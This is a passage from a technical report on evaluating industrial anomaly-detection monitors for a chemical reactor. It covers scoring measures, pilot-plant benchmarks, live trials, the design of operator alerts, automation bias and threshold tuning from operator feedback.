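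One remedy is to give whole-event credit only if the detector flags more than a set percentage of the fault. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested this rule and several other replacements by scoring random detectors on six benchmarks. A single random attempt rarely scored well under any of the replacements, but some gave high scores when Lyu kept the best of several attempts. Under affiliation-F1, the best of three random attempts scored close to the best real detector on a quarter of the data series, and the best of 41 did so on 98%. Scores under the percentage rule and measures based on the precision–recall curve barely changed, except on one benchmark. A buyer should therefore ask how many runs a vendor made before choosing the result it advertises.

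No measure suits every plant. Sørbø and Ruocco (2023) compared twenty measures in *Navigating the Metric Maze* and concluded that the measure must be chosen to fit the task. An engineer can check any measure by using it to score a random detector, as *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) does. If the random detector scores well, the measure is useless for that test.

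### Late thresholds and misleading averages

Choosing the threshold after the test can make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose the four upsets in the reactor's test months reach peak scores of 9, 7, 6 and 3, and the highest score at any other time is 5.8. An engineer who sees these scores and then picks a threshold of 5.9 can report that the monitor detected three of the four upsets with no false alarms. If the threshold based on earlier data would have been 6.5, the fair result is two out of four. A threshold of 5.9 is also barely above the highest normal score, so the next hot week could cause false alarms.

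Averages can hide a fault that the monitor never detects. For example, four weeks of slow fouling produce 80,640 abnormal readings, while a loss of cooling produces 20 before the reactor trips. A monitor that flags all of the fouling and none of the cooling loss has a true-positive rate of 99.98%. Counting events instead of readings lowers the rate to 50%, which better reflects the missed fault but still doesn't identify it.

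### Records from real plants

In *NoBOOM*, Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) released what they describe as the first collection of real chemical-process data for anomaly detection. It includes labelled records from a running process at the German company BASF and from several laboratory and pilot plants. BASF did not allow the researchers to share every detail of its process, so outsiders can tell whether a detector missed a fault there but may not be able to work out why. The documentation for the laboratory and pilot plants covers the equipment, the operation and each fault. Wagner and colleagues also checked the collection for bias and for faults obvious enough to make the test trivial.

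Some of the pilot-plant data come from two distillation columns, which separate liquids by boiling point, at the Technical University of Munich. Muraleedharan and colleagues recorded a reading every 30 seconds in three kinds of run:

| Material | Normal runs | Runs with faults | Hours of steady operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 4 | 8 | 520 |
| Butanol and water | 3 | 6 | 80 |
| OME, a fuel additive | 4 | 3 | 30 |

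Some faults occurred naturally, and the researchers caused others, for example by partly closing a feed valve to imitate a clogged pipe or by loosening the pipes to a level sensor. For the deliberate faults, they labelled three phases: the fault exists but is not yet visible in the data, the fault is visible, and the plant is recovering after someone has removed the cause. Testers can use these labels to measure how long a detector takes to respond and to avoid counting an alert during recovery as a false alarm.

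The normal runs are useful too because their data is untidy. The feed pump had only a hand-set valve, so the flow drifted without any fault, and the weighing scale readings had harmless spikes. A monitor trained on smooth simulated data would probably flag both.

But the records leave out startup and shutdown, and the columns are only 5 and 7 cm wide. To study a process that never reaches a steady state, researchers can use the batch distillation data from Arweiler and colleagues, which covers 119 runs and pairs fault-free runs with deliberately faulty ones.

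### Thirty methods on a pilot plant

Hartung and colleagues tested 30 methods on the continuous distillation data, 26 based on neural networks and four simpler ones. They prepared the data and scored the results the same way for every method, and allowed each up to 24 hours of computing. Besides F1, they reported the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all thresholds.

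| | Simulator | Butanol | OME | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.859 | 0.538 | 0.629 | 0.428 |
| Best F1 | 0.911 | 0.624 | 0.718 | 0.531 |
| Average AUPRC | 0.906 | 0.376 | 0.491 | 0.216 |
| Abnormal share of test samples | – | 41% | 36% | 25% |
| F1 from flagging every sample | – | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

*Scores and shares from Hartung and colleagues. The last row follows from the shares.*

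The pilot-plant scores look even weaker when compared with the last row. On butanol, the average method did worse than a rule that flags everything. The comparison is rough because Hartung and colleagues scored the overlap between stretches of time rather than individual samples, but it suggests that many of these methods had learned little that was useful.

Even the method with the best butanol score would be unworkable in a control room. If its precision and recall were both 0.624, it would have flagged about 26% of normal samples, which would mean about 750 false flags a day at the reactor.

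No method consistently performed best. The tables in the supporting information for Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues' paper show that one recurrent network had the best F1 on butanol and water but came 28th of 30 on both OME and the simulator. Another network, GenAD, had the highest AUPRC on OME but the second-lowest F1. An engineer who chose a method from the simulator results, or from a single measure, could easily have picked one of the worst for the actual plant.

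Hartung and colleagues conclude that neural networks outperform simple methods on real data, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. On each dataset, they compare a single simple method with the best of 26 networks, which gives the networks more chances to produce a high score. On the water dataset, they report an F1 of 0.433 for the simple method, although their supporting tables list PCA at 0.463 (the best network scored 0.531). Averaged over the three datasets, the four simple methods scored 0.548, close to the 0.564 of the best family of networks, and they had the highest average AUPRC of any family.

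Their explanation for the drop from simulator to plant is more convincing. Real faults grow gradually, often within the range of normal variation. The control system also masks them, as the reactor's controller masks fouling. Hartung and colleagues rule out labelling errors because they know when each fault began and ended. But Muraleedharan and colleagues labelled the naturally occurring faults by inspecting the data, so those times are less certain than the times of deliberate faults.

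### Eleven detectors at a fixed alarm budget

F1 and AUPRC do not show how a monitor performs at the alarm rate a control room has agreed to. Blakely, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, fixed the false-positive rate at 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day, before seeing any results. He then compared 11 detectors on the 53-channel Tennessee Eastman simulator and on a real 143-channel test loop that circulates liquid sodium.

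He took recordings of normal operation and altered them with software to imitate nine types of disturbance. Two of these types needed equipment that the simulator lacks. Each type came in four degrees of severity, and the main results use the second degree, in which readings often move far from normal but stay within their allowed ranges. The classical methods were PCA reconstruction, Hotelling's T², change-point detection and isolation forest, which measures how few random splits it takes to separate a sample from the rest. The neural methods were an autoencoder and a recurrent forecaster.

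| Type of disturbance | Classical, plant | Neural, plant | Classical, simulator | Neural, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several temperature sensors shifted together | 1.00 | 0.12 | – | – |
| Oscillating flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Small setpoint changes | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Linked readings moved consistently | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
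| Sensors pinned at unusual values | 1.00 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Loss of sensor precision | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Replayed readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slow drift with gaps | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Share of disturbed samples flagged by the best detector in each group, from Blakely.*

On the plant data, a classical detector flagged every disturbed sample for seven of the nine disturbance types, while the best neural result was 12%. The other five detectors check for broken dependencies or causal links between sensors. Between them, they flagged every disturbed sample for three of the nine types, but four of the five were run on only some of the channels because using all of them would have taken too much computation.

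A neural detector that flags 12% of the samples in a long disturbance has still raised an alert, so a figure of 0.12 does not mean that operators would miss 88% of events. The best result was also chosen from four classical detectors but only two neural ones, and Blakely did not tune any detector to either plant. Even so, the gap is too wide to be explained by group size alone.

Results on the simulator were a poor guide to how often a detector would work on the real plant. The classical detectors easily caught oscillating flow on the simulator but almost always missed it on the plant. The ranking of detectors carried over somewhat better, with about 22% of pairs changing order between the two processes at the 0.1% budget. Rankings changed more between types of disturbance within one process than between the two processes. Someone choosing a monitor may therefore learn more from a test at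 another plant on the faults they care about than from a test at their own plant on different faults, though Blakely had only two processes to compare.

All the detectors missed replayed readings, in which old data replace live data. This is unsurprising, since the old data are genuine records of normal operation. A plant needs another way to detect replay, such as an independent instrument whose readings do not pass through the same data link.

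Change-point detection did worse than random guessing on sensors pinned at one value, with an AUROC of about 0.44, although it reached 1.00 on four other fault types. The method scores how fast readings change. A pinned sensor lacks even ordinary noise, so it scored lower than a healthy one. PCA reconstruction, which compares levels, reached 1.00 on the pinned sensors. But those sensors were stuck far from their usual values, unlike the Buncefield gauge, which stuck at an ordinary level.

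Blakely also tested a plain limit alarm. It raised no false alarms, but it detected none of the disturbances at the severity used in the table. When he allowed the most severe disturbances to leave the normal range, the alarm's median detection rate was only 0.11. These results support adding a learned monitor for subtle disturbances, but they don't show that it can replace the limit alarm.

The study has several limits. Of the 2,796 segments in the sodium loop's record, 96.4% were steady operation and none were startup, shutdown or trouble. Blakely expects neural networks to perform best at a plant that spends much of its time in transition, because a fixed statistical model of normal operation would not fit there, but he had no data to test this. The disturbances were synthetic, and when the software altered a valve command, the other recorded signals did not change as they would in a real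 plant. He also set the thresholds on data the detectors had trained on, so the real false-alarm rates could be higher than 0.1%.

The missing detection times matter as much for a fast hazard. Three of the four classical detectors used windows of 500 readings, which span just over four hours at this rate, so a score of 1.00 doesn't show that they would warn the reactor's operators within minutes.

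Blakely reaches the opposite conclusion about neural networks from Hartung and colleagues, but their tests used different plants, faults and scoring, so they don't show which is right. At a 0.1% alarm budget, only the highest scores on normal data matter, and a network can separate most faults from most normal data while still producing a few very high scores on normal days. Until someone tests the same detectors both ways, PCA is the sensible first choice for a steadily running reactor, and a network should have to beat it at the agreed alarm budget.

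### Production machines

A machine that makes a product in stages rarely runs steadily, so it is a better place to look for the reversal that Blakely expects. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series*, Krasnikov, Meitz and colleagues (2026) collected 334 production runs from 118 machines of one type, with stages that varied in length and order. They used only machines in their first two months of service, so that the models would not learn from worn equipment. They then tested the models on 46 other runs, 22 of which people had labelled as abnormal.

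A convolutional autoencoder, which looks for patterns over short and long stretches of time, reached an average F1 of 0.991. Two recurrent autoencoders reached 0.918 and 0.853. Isolation forest reached 0.120 and in five attempts found no abnormal runs. By contrast, Wen and Chen found almost no difference between isolation forest (AUROC 0.952) and the autoencoder (0.957) on simulated aircraft engines. Those engines wear out steadily, so the order of events matters less.

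The machine study suggests that order matters when a process has many stages. Krasnikov and colleagues gave isolation forest only summary statistics for each run, and a statistic such as the average can be the same for two runs whose stages happen in a different order.

But the size of the gap is unreliable. The researchers chose the autoencoders' thresholds afterwards, on the same 46 runs, and acknowledge that the results are a best case. Isolation forest scored 0.120, but flagging all 46 runs would have scored 0.65, so the researchers apparently did not choose its threshold in the same way.

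The test set was also small and had an unusually high proportion of faults. Even a model that raised no false alarms on the 24 normal runs could, with 95% confidence, raise them on up to 12% of normal runs in general. Since the models classified each run as a whole, the scores do not show whether an alert would come early enough to save the product.

### A test for the reactor

The test on the reactor itself should measure what its operators would experience. The engineer first finalizes the model, the limit, the rule for consecutive readings and the results that would count as a pass. A trial run on the four held-out months of data can expose obvious mistakes, but the main test uses live data.

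For six months the monitor receives live readings and records its alerts without showing them to the operators. The operators log upsets as usual, and their log is independent evidence because the monitor cannot influence it. If they could see the alerts and started a pump each time, nobody would know afterwards which alerts had been right. Live running also reveals problems that may not appear in a tidy historical table, such as late readings and missing values. An engineer reviews the alerts every day, tells the control room about any that point to real danger, and marks those cases in the results.

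Each fault counts once, however many readings the monitor flags. An alert counts as a detection only if it comes after the fault begins and early enough to be useful. If a loss of cooling leads to a trip in 10 minutes and the operator needs the last 4, the alert must come within the first 6 minutes, or 12 readings. A detector that flags 1% of readings at random would meet this deadline 11% of the time. If an alert at any point during an eight-hour fault counted, the same detector would almost certainly get credit for a detection.

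When the deadline is several weeks, a false alarm can be mistaken for a detection. If false alarms arrive at random, averaging one a week, the chance of at least one during four weeks of fouling is 98%. With the stricter fouling budget of one false alarm a year, the chance falls to about 7%. The engineer should also check that the alert points to the cooling system before accepting it as a detection.

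For every detection, the engineer records the time left before the trip, the time of the ordinary alarm and the time of the operator's first action. The shortest warning matters more than the average because a single late alert can lead to a shutdown. If operators usually act before the monitor's alert, the monitor adds little for that fault.

False alarms should be reported per shift, because that is how operators experience them. Six months contain about 546 eight-hour shifts, and a budget of one false alarm a week allows 26 in that time. If half of them occur during feed changes, which take up 5% of operating time, the rate is about one per 40 shifts' worth of steady production and one per two shifts' worth of feed changes.

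Six months will produce about six minor upsets and probably no loss of cooling, so the engineer has to add artificial faults to copies of the recorded data. Wen and Chen did this with ten types of fault in building meters and reported each type separately. They caution that such tests measure how sensitive a model is to a pattern, not whether it can find real equipment failures. The inserted fault should include the controller's response, because if the temperature rises in the altered record while the cooling valve stays still, the monitor may detect a mismatch that would never occur at the reactor. A simulation of the control loop or a record of an earlier upset can supply the valve movement.

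The results then go into a table with a row for each fault and operating regime:

| Fault | Regime | Events | Detected in time | Typical lead over the ordinary alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor cooling upset | Steady production | 5 real | 4 | 2 minutes |
| Minor cooling upset | Feed change | 1 real | 0 | – |
| Loss of cooling | Steady production | 20 inserted | 20 | 1.5 minutes |
| Loss of cooling | Feed change | 20 inserted | 8 | 0.5 minutes |
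| Stuck water-flow meter | Steady production | 20 inserted | 2 | No ordinary alarm |

*Illustrative figures.*

The monitor detected 34 of the 66 events, but that total depends mostly on how many faults of each kind the engineer inserted. The company can act on the separate rows instead. They support trying the alerts with operators during steady production, although twenty inserted faults are far too few to claim that the monitor is reliable. The operators should know that the monitor often misses a loss of cooling during feed changes. The engineer could add a heat-balance check for the stuck meter and test again, but that test would need new data because the first six months have now influenced the design.

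## Putting alerts before operators

When the silent trial ends, operators start to see the monitor's alerts. An alert prevents a shutdown only if the operator notices it, understands it, decides what to do, acts and confirms that the action worked. Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar (2017) give a similar list for ordinary alarms in *Plug the Holes in the Swiss Cheese Model*.

### From alert to action

In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues timed the first two steps with 61 chemical engineering students. The students watched a simulated distillation column and chose the cause of each fault from a list. In one scenario, a pump slowly failed, and the first alarm sounded after 24 seconds. Of the 30 students who had only ordinary alarms, 17 opened the matching trend, on average 9 seconds after the alarm. The average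 diagnosis came 2.5 minutes after the alarm.

Measured times for the later steps are scarce, so the table uses assumed values for them. Times are counted from when the reactor's cooling fails, and the alert comes 1.5 minutes later.

| Step | At the reactor | Time taken | Finished at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Opens the temperature trend | 9 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| Understanding | Works out that the cooling water has stopped | 141 seconds | 4 minutes |
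| Deciding | Chooses to start the standby pump | 30 seconds | 4.5 minutes |
| Acting | Starts the pump | 60 seconds | 5.5 minutes |
| Confirming | Sees the flow return and the temperature level off | 120 seconds | 7.5 minutes |

*The first two times come from Adhitya and colleagues' students. The others are illustrative.*

The sequence takes 6 of the 8.5 minutes between the alert and the trip. If the pump fails to start, the operator has 2.5 minutes left to try something else. An operator who waits for the ordinary alarm starts the pump at 9 minutes and can't confirm that it worked before the trip at 10 minutes, because confirmation would take until 11. The stricter alarm rule delays the alert to 3.5 minutes and confirmation to 9.5, which leaves only half a minute for a second attempt.

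These averages also understate how long diagnosis would take in a real plant, where the slowest responses still count. Adhitya and colleagues removed six diagnoses that took much longer than the rest.

The study mainly tested whether earlier warnings help. In half of the tasks, a display predicted each alarm, on average 28 seconds ahead. The mean time from the start of the scenario to a diagnosis fell from 144 to 124 seconds with the predictions. Accuracy did not improve (0.65 out of 1 with the predictions and 0.70 without, a difference that could be chance). The best third of the students scored 0.94 either way, while the weakest third's score fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Even so, more than 77% of the students called the predictions helpful. An early alert at the reactor may therefore speed up a wrong diagnosis as easily as a right one.

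### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994 an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, slightly injured 26 people and caused about £48 million of damage. Adhitya and colleagues, citing an earlier study, report that the two operators on duty received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.3 seconds, about 26 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins.

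Two operators could not have worked through all 275 alarms in the time they had. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, in Chemical Processing, describes an experiment in which professional operators averaged between 19 and 26 seconds per alarm, and a queue formed at 30 alarms per ten minutes. Even at 19 seconds per alarm, two people splitting the work would have needed about 44 minutes.

The alarms were only part of the problem. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. A learned monitor might have detected the closed valve, because it is unusual for a valve shown as open to have no flow through it. But if its alert had gone to the same list as the alarms,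 operators would have had to find it among 275 entries.

A monitor can also cause a small flood of alerts itself. When the reactor's cooling fails, the temperature, the valve position and the heat balance all depart from normal. If the monitor sent a separate alert for each, the operator would have to work out that they were connected, so it should group them into one. It should also hold back its fouling alerts during a flood, since fouling can wait until the next day.

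Adding smarter alerts doesn't remove the need to clear out unnecessary old ones. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes an experiment in which alarm rationalisation (reviewing alarms and removing or reranking those that don't need a prompt response) and automation of routine tasks improved performance. But participants sent about as much gas to the flare with "smart" alarms as with unreviewed ones.

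### What the alert should contain

An anomaly score of 8.3 gives an operator nothing to act on. A usable alert for the loss of cooling has five parts:

| Part | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors responsible | Contents 3 °C hotter than expected for this feed and valve position | Directs attention to the cooling |
| Trend | Rising 2 °C a minute for 1.5 minutes | Separates a fault from a brief spike |
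| Time to the limit | Trip in 8.5 minutes at the present rate | Shows whether there is time to check first |
| Suggested check | Read the cooling-water flow | Tests the alert with other evidence |
| Confidence | About one alert in five has been a real upset | Sets how much weight to give it |

*Illustrative figures.*

The alert's first line describes a disagreement between readings and doesn't say which sensor is faulty, because the sensor with the largest residual may be healthy. The time to the limit needs the words "at the present rate", since a real runaway would reach the limit sooner.

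An alert that suggests a check is safer than one that suggests a remedy. If the alert is wrong, reading a flow meter takes only a few seconds. The check should use an instrument that the model does not read, or the operator may see the same faulty reading on another screen.

The confidence figure comes from the monitor's history. At the agreed alarm budget, 12 of the reactor's 64 alerts a year would be real if the monitor caught every upset. This figure is more useful than a probability produced by the model, which may be only weakly related to how often the alerts are right. The engineer should calculate the figure separately for feed changes, when the monitor performs worse.

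### Explanations and trust

Showing which readings caused an alert helps explain it, and explanations can improve decisions. In *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. They did better with an AI that marked the suspicious areas on a heatmap than with one that gave only a verdict.

That benefit depends on the explanation being right. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* describes two experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Highlights made people faster, but their effect on errors depended heavily on whether the AI and its highlights were accurate. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 people judged explanations of possible defects in images. An explanation counted as misleading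 if a person found it helpful but reached the wrong verdict. The share of misleading responses ranged from 3.1% to 18.4% across three methods, and people found the method with the highest share slightly more helpful than the other two.

People's trust ratings are poor evidence that an explanation works. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep recordings, participants rated their trust in an AI without explanations at 7.3 and in one with them at 8.8. They rated their confidence in their own scoring at 8.4. But one participant who relied on the explanations performed poorly, and the researchers judged that person's trust misplaced.

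*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that helps reconcile these results. Explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A heatmap over a scratch is easy to check because the worker can look at the scratch. A ranking of 42 sensor contributions is probably hard to check, but "Cooling valve open, no water flow" is easy if the operator can see the flow meter. None of these experiments used process alarms, so a plant should test its own display by including some false alerts and counting operators' correct decisions.

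### The formaldehyde-plant study

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used a setting closer to a control room. They wanted to predict whether an operator would respond correctly to an alarm, using only data that a plant's computers can record without cameras or wearable sensors. Ninety-two volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, and the analysis covered 87 of them.

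The volunteers worked in four groups. The first had unranked alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms ranked by priority, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI adviser that detected the fault, warned of its consequences and gave a shortened list of steps.

Every participant faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. The third resembled the reactor's loss of cooling but also came with a flood of alarms. Only a field worker could repair this fault, so the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating until the scenario ended at 18 minutes.

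The simulator logged the number of alarms, how many the operator acknowledged, which displays they opened and how quickly they acted. A Bayesian network, which models how the variables depend on one another, used these records and the type of fault and support to classify 89.5% of outcomes correctly. A logistic regression classified 86% correctly, and always predicting success would have been right about 72% of the time. The network identified 78% of the failures.

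The time to the first control action added nothing useful in either model, so reacting quickly was not a sign of reacting correctly. The network's strongest predictor was the number of alarms, followed by the scenario. But the alarm count covers the whole run, and a person who is losing control of a reactor sets off more alarms, so the count is partly a result of the failure it is supposed to predict. To step in, a supervisor would need a prediction from the first few minutes, which is harder to make.

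The two models disagree about which support helped in the alarm flood:

| Support | Chance of success, Bayesian network | Chance of success, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 31% |
| Ranked alarms | 52% | 38% |
| Ranked alarms and on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| All of these and the AI adviser | 31% | 45% |

*Estimates for the third fault, from Amazu and colleagues.*

The regression has one coefficient for the level of support, so it can hardly represent a tool that helps with one fault and hinders with another. The direct comparisons between groups are a better guide. In the flood, ranking the alarms significantly reduced failures, but neither adding on-screen procedures nor adding the adviser made a significant difference to the failure rate.

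With the two easier faults, the adviser helped people react and recover faster, and with the second of these it also made the consequences less serious. The share of people who failed did not change significantly. Adhitya and colleagues found much the same with predicted alarms, in that improvements in speed were easier to demonstrate than improvements in accuracy.

The adviser did seem to lighten the work. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) compared 41 people on the same simulated plant, some with the adviser and some without. Those who had it showed smaller pupils during critical alarms in all three scenarios. This is a sign of lower mental load, but operators under less strain do not necessarily handle an alarm flood better. The adviser had no significant effect on pulse, skin temperature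 or skin conductance.

### Wrong advice, ignored alerts and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. At the reactor, an operator who adds water because of a false reading makes an error of commission, while one who ignores a rising temperature because the monitor has not raised an alert makes an error of omission.

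Results differ on how common this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a trial with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people whose first choice differed from the AI's switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they were only somewhat able to tell good advice from bad. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy and members of the public both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

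Professional operators may do better than these figures suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the others used paid online workers who had little reason to check the AI. However, an hour-long study cannot reproduce the boredom of a night shift or the experience of two years of correct alerts.

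*Trusting the Tool* lists measures that reduce over-reliance, including having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The engineer who reviews fouling could write down their interpretation of the heat-balance trend before opening the monitor's advice. For a sudden loss of cooling, the display could first show the readings and the suggested check, and offer a remedy only after the operator has made the check.

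False alarms, by contrast, lead people to ignore the aid altogether. If the reactor's operators dismissed one alert in four, they would miss about three real upsets a year. The easiest way to prevent this is to make alerts quick to check. At one minute each, checking all 64 alerts takes about an hour a year, but if each check requires a phone call and a walk to the pump, operators will soon start to skip checks.

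Operators who depend on advice can also become less aware of what the plant is doing. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, found that decision support improved performance and reduced workload, but warned that operators may become less aware of the situation as they rely on its guidance. Mancuso et al. (2025) describe the same trade-off, in which less automation supports awareness but demands more mental effort. These findings concern awareness during a task. Manual skill is lost over months or years, so a single simulator session cannot measure the loss. A plant can track it by timing the same drill each year, during the occasional shifts without the monitor.

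### When an operator can correct the model

Companies often answer doubts about a model by promising to keep a human in the loop. Usually this means that the model recommends and the operator has the final say, an arrangement that *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) describes for factories. The same survey cites a study, based on a review of 60 papers and expert interviews, that found systematic differences between how academics describe trust, oversight and control and how industrial experts experience them. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) argues that a person's capacity to perform oversight limits how good it can be, and warns against plans that assume "a tireless reviewer".

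The final say is worth little unless the operator has attention to spare, evidence from outside the model, time to use it, the skill to act without advice and equipment that responds. The reactor can fail on each of these:

| Condition | When the reactor fails it |
|---|---|
| Attention | During a feed change the operator is busy, and the monitor missed 12 of 20 inserted cooling losses |
| Separate evidence | The thermometer sticks at 120 °C, and the monitor, the controller and the display all use it |
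| Time | The monitor may cut the feed after a two-minute veto period, but a diagnosis takes about 2.5 minutes |
| Skill | The operator has not started the standby pump without a prompt for two years |
| Working equipment | The standby pump shares a power supply with the pump that failed |

*Illustrative cases.*

The operator can veto the automatic action, but the veto period is too short to give the operator real control. A longer period would help, but it would also delay an action that was automated to save time. The stuck thermometer is a worse problem because the operator has no reason to doubt a steady reading of 120 °C. A flow meter on the cooling water would help with this fault, but more training would not.

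A company can test the promise on a simulator. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* that plants could use their experimental design for drills. For the reactor, some drills should include a correct alert, some a false alert, and some a fault with no alert. The operators should not know which to expect. The trainer records whether they take the right action before the reactor trips. If they usually miss the fault when there is no alert, the company should not count them as a safeguard against faults the monitor misses, and should add an ordinary alarm on a separate sensor.

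## Learning from operators' feedback

Operators' answers to alerts can improve the monitor, but there are few of them. The agreed alarm budget allows about 64 alerts a year for the reactor, and at most 12 of those concern real upsets. With so little data, an engineer has to know why the operator gave each answer. An operator may click "false alarm" after checking the water flow and finding it normal, or only because nothing bad happened after the alert.

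### Kinds of feedback

| Feedback | Example at the reactor | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The operator marks an alert true or false | The alert threshold | The operator may not have checked |
| Fault label | "Cooling pump stopped" | A classifier that names faults | Each fault has few examples |
| Corrected cause | "The thermometer reads high, the cooling is fine" | The weight given to each detector | The operator may be guessing |
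| Work order | The crew finds scale on the cooling surfaces | An earlier verdict, which it confirms or overturns | It arrives weeks later |
| Operator's action | Someone starts the standby pump after the alert | The list of alerts that may have prevented an upset | People also act on false alerts |

Plants already keep some of these records for other reasons. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) lists shutdown logs, incident investigations and maintenance orders, and says extracting labels from them adds almost no cost. But a shutdown log contains only the faults that led to a shutdown.

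Combining records helps catch errors in any one of them. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) describes fault labels built from operator logs, controller fault codes and maintenance records. The researchers excluded readings taken between a failure and the return to normal operation. Where the maintenance schedule was available, they treated planned maintenance as known context instead of labelling it a failure.

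### Moving the threshold

The simplest use of a verdict is to move the threshold a little after each mistake. Raginsky, Willett and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Noise and Limited Feedback*, give a rule for this. Their detector flags readings with a low likelihood, so the directions below are reversed to suit an anomaly score, where high means abnormal. With a threshold τ and a fixed step η:

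1. Flag the reading if its score is above τ.
2. If the operator finds a false alarm, raise τ by η.
3. If the operator reports a fault that the monitor missed, lower τ by η.
4. If the monitor was right, or nobody gave an answer, leave τ alone.
5. If τ has left the permitted band, move it back to the nearest edge.

For example, the reactor's threshold might start at 6.5, with a step of 0.1 and a band from 5.5 to 7.5.

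| Score | Threshold | Monitor | Operator's finding | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | 6.5 | Alert | False alarm | 6.6 |
| 7.4 | 6.6 | Alert | Real upset | 6.6 |
| 6.3 | 6.6 | No alert | Missed upset | 6.5 |
| 6.7 | 6.5 | Alert | False alarm | 6.6 |

*Illustrative figures.*

Equal steps give a false alarm and a missed upset the same weight. The threshold then settles only when the two are equally common, which conflicts with a budget that accepts several false alarms for each real upset. If the reactor has one false alarm a week and nobody reports a missed upset, the threshold reaches the top of its band in ten weeks. The engineer can correct this by making the downward step larger. If the plant accepts 52 false alarms for each missed upset, the downward step should be 52 times the upward one. However, a single mistaken report of a missed upset would then send the threshold to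 the bottom of the band.

Raginsky and colleagues tested the rule on simulated data in which the operator always answered an alert but reported only a fifth of the missed anomalies. The rule made 34 errors, 31 of them misses, compared with 46 errors for the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight. The test counted only the first 25 readings after each change as abnormal and treated the new conditions as normal from then on. That definition would be wrong for fouling, which is still a fault after four weeks.

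### Choosing which cases to ask about

Active learning means asking people about the cases whose answers would teach the model most. In another version of the rule, the monitor requests an answer with a probability that depends on how close the score *s* is to the threshold:

probability of asking = 1 ÷ (1 + |s − τ|)

At a threshold of 6.5, the probability of asking the operator is 91% for a score of 6.6 and 14% for a score of 0.5. Even 14% would mean about 400 questions a day at the reactor, which produces 2,880 readings a day, most with low scores. Raginsky and colleagues rescale the scores to keep the number of requests reasonable. On 902 days of e-mail records from the energy company Enron, their method requested 91 labels and made 73 errors, while the best fixed threshold made 143. Those labels came from a program that compared the wording of the e-mails, so the experiment provides little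 evidence about how the method would work with answers from tired or hurried people.

*Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017) describes Active Anomaly Discovery, a method in which a person labels the highest-scoring case instead. After each label, the method adjusts the weights of its detectors so that confirmed anomalies tend to score above confirmed normal cases. *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (2019) extends the method to live data and reports that labeling the top-scoring case finds true anomalies quickly. This suits an engineer searching old records. In a control room, the highest-scoring case is often a fault that everyone already knows about, so labeling a borderline case would be more useful.

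Changing the weights of two detectors can help separate false alarms from real upsets. Suppose a false alarm scored 8 on PCA and 2 on the heat balance, while a real upset scored 4 and 6. With equal weights, both get a combined score of 5. With weights of 0.3 for PCA and 0.7 for the heat balance, the false alarm gets 3.8 and the real upset 5.4. But two cases are far too few to justify the change, because the next real upset could be one that only PCA detects.

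### Training on the answers

A classifier trained on thousands of labels can learn how to combine detectors. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which EDF uses to check its forecasts of the next day's electricity production. Each forecast has 48 half-hourly values. Every day the system sends experts a short list of the most unusual forecasts, and the experts' verdicts become labels for retraining.

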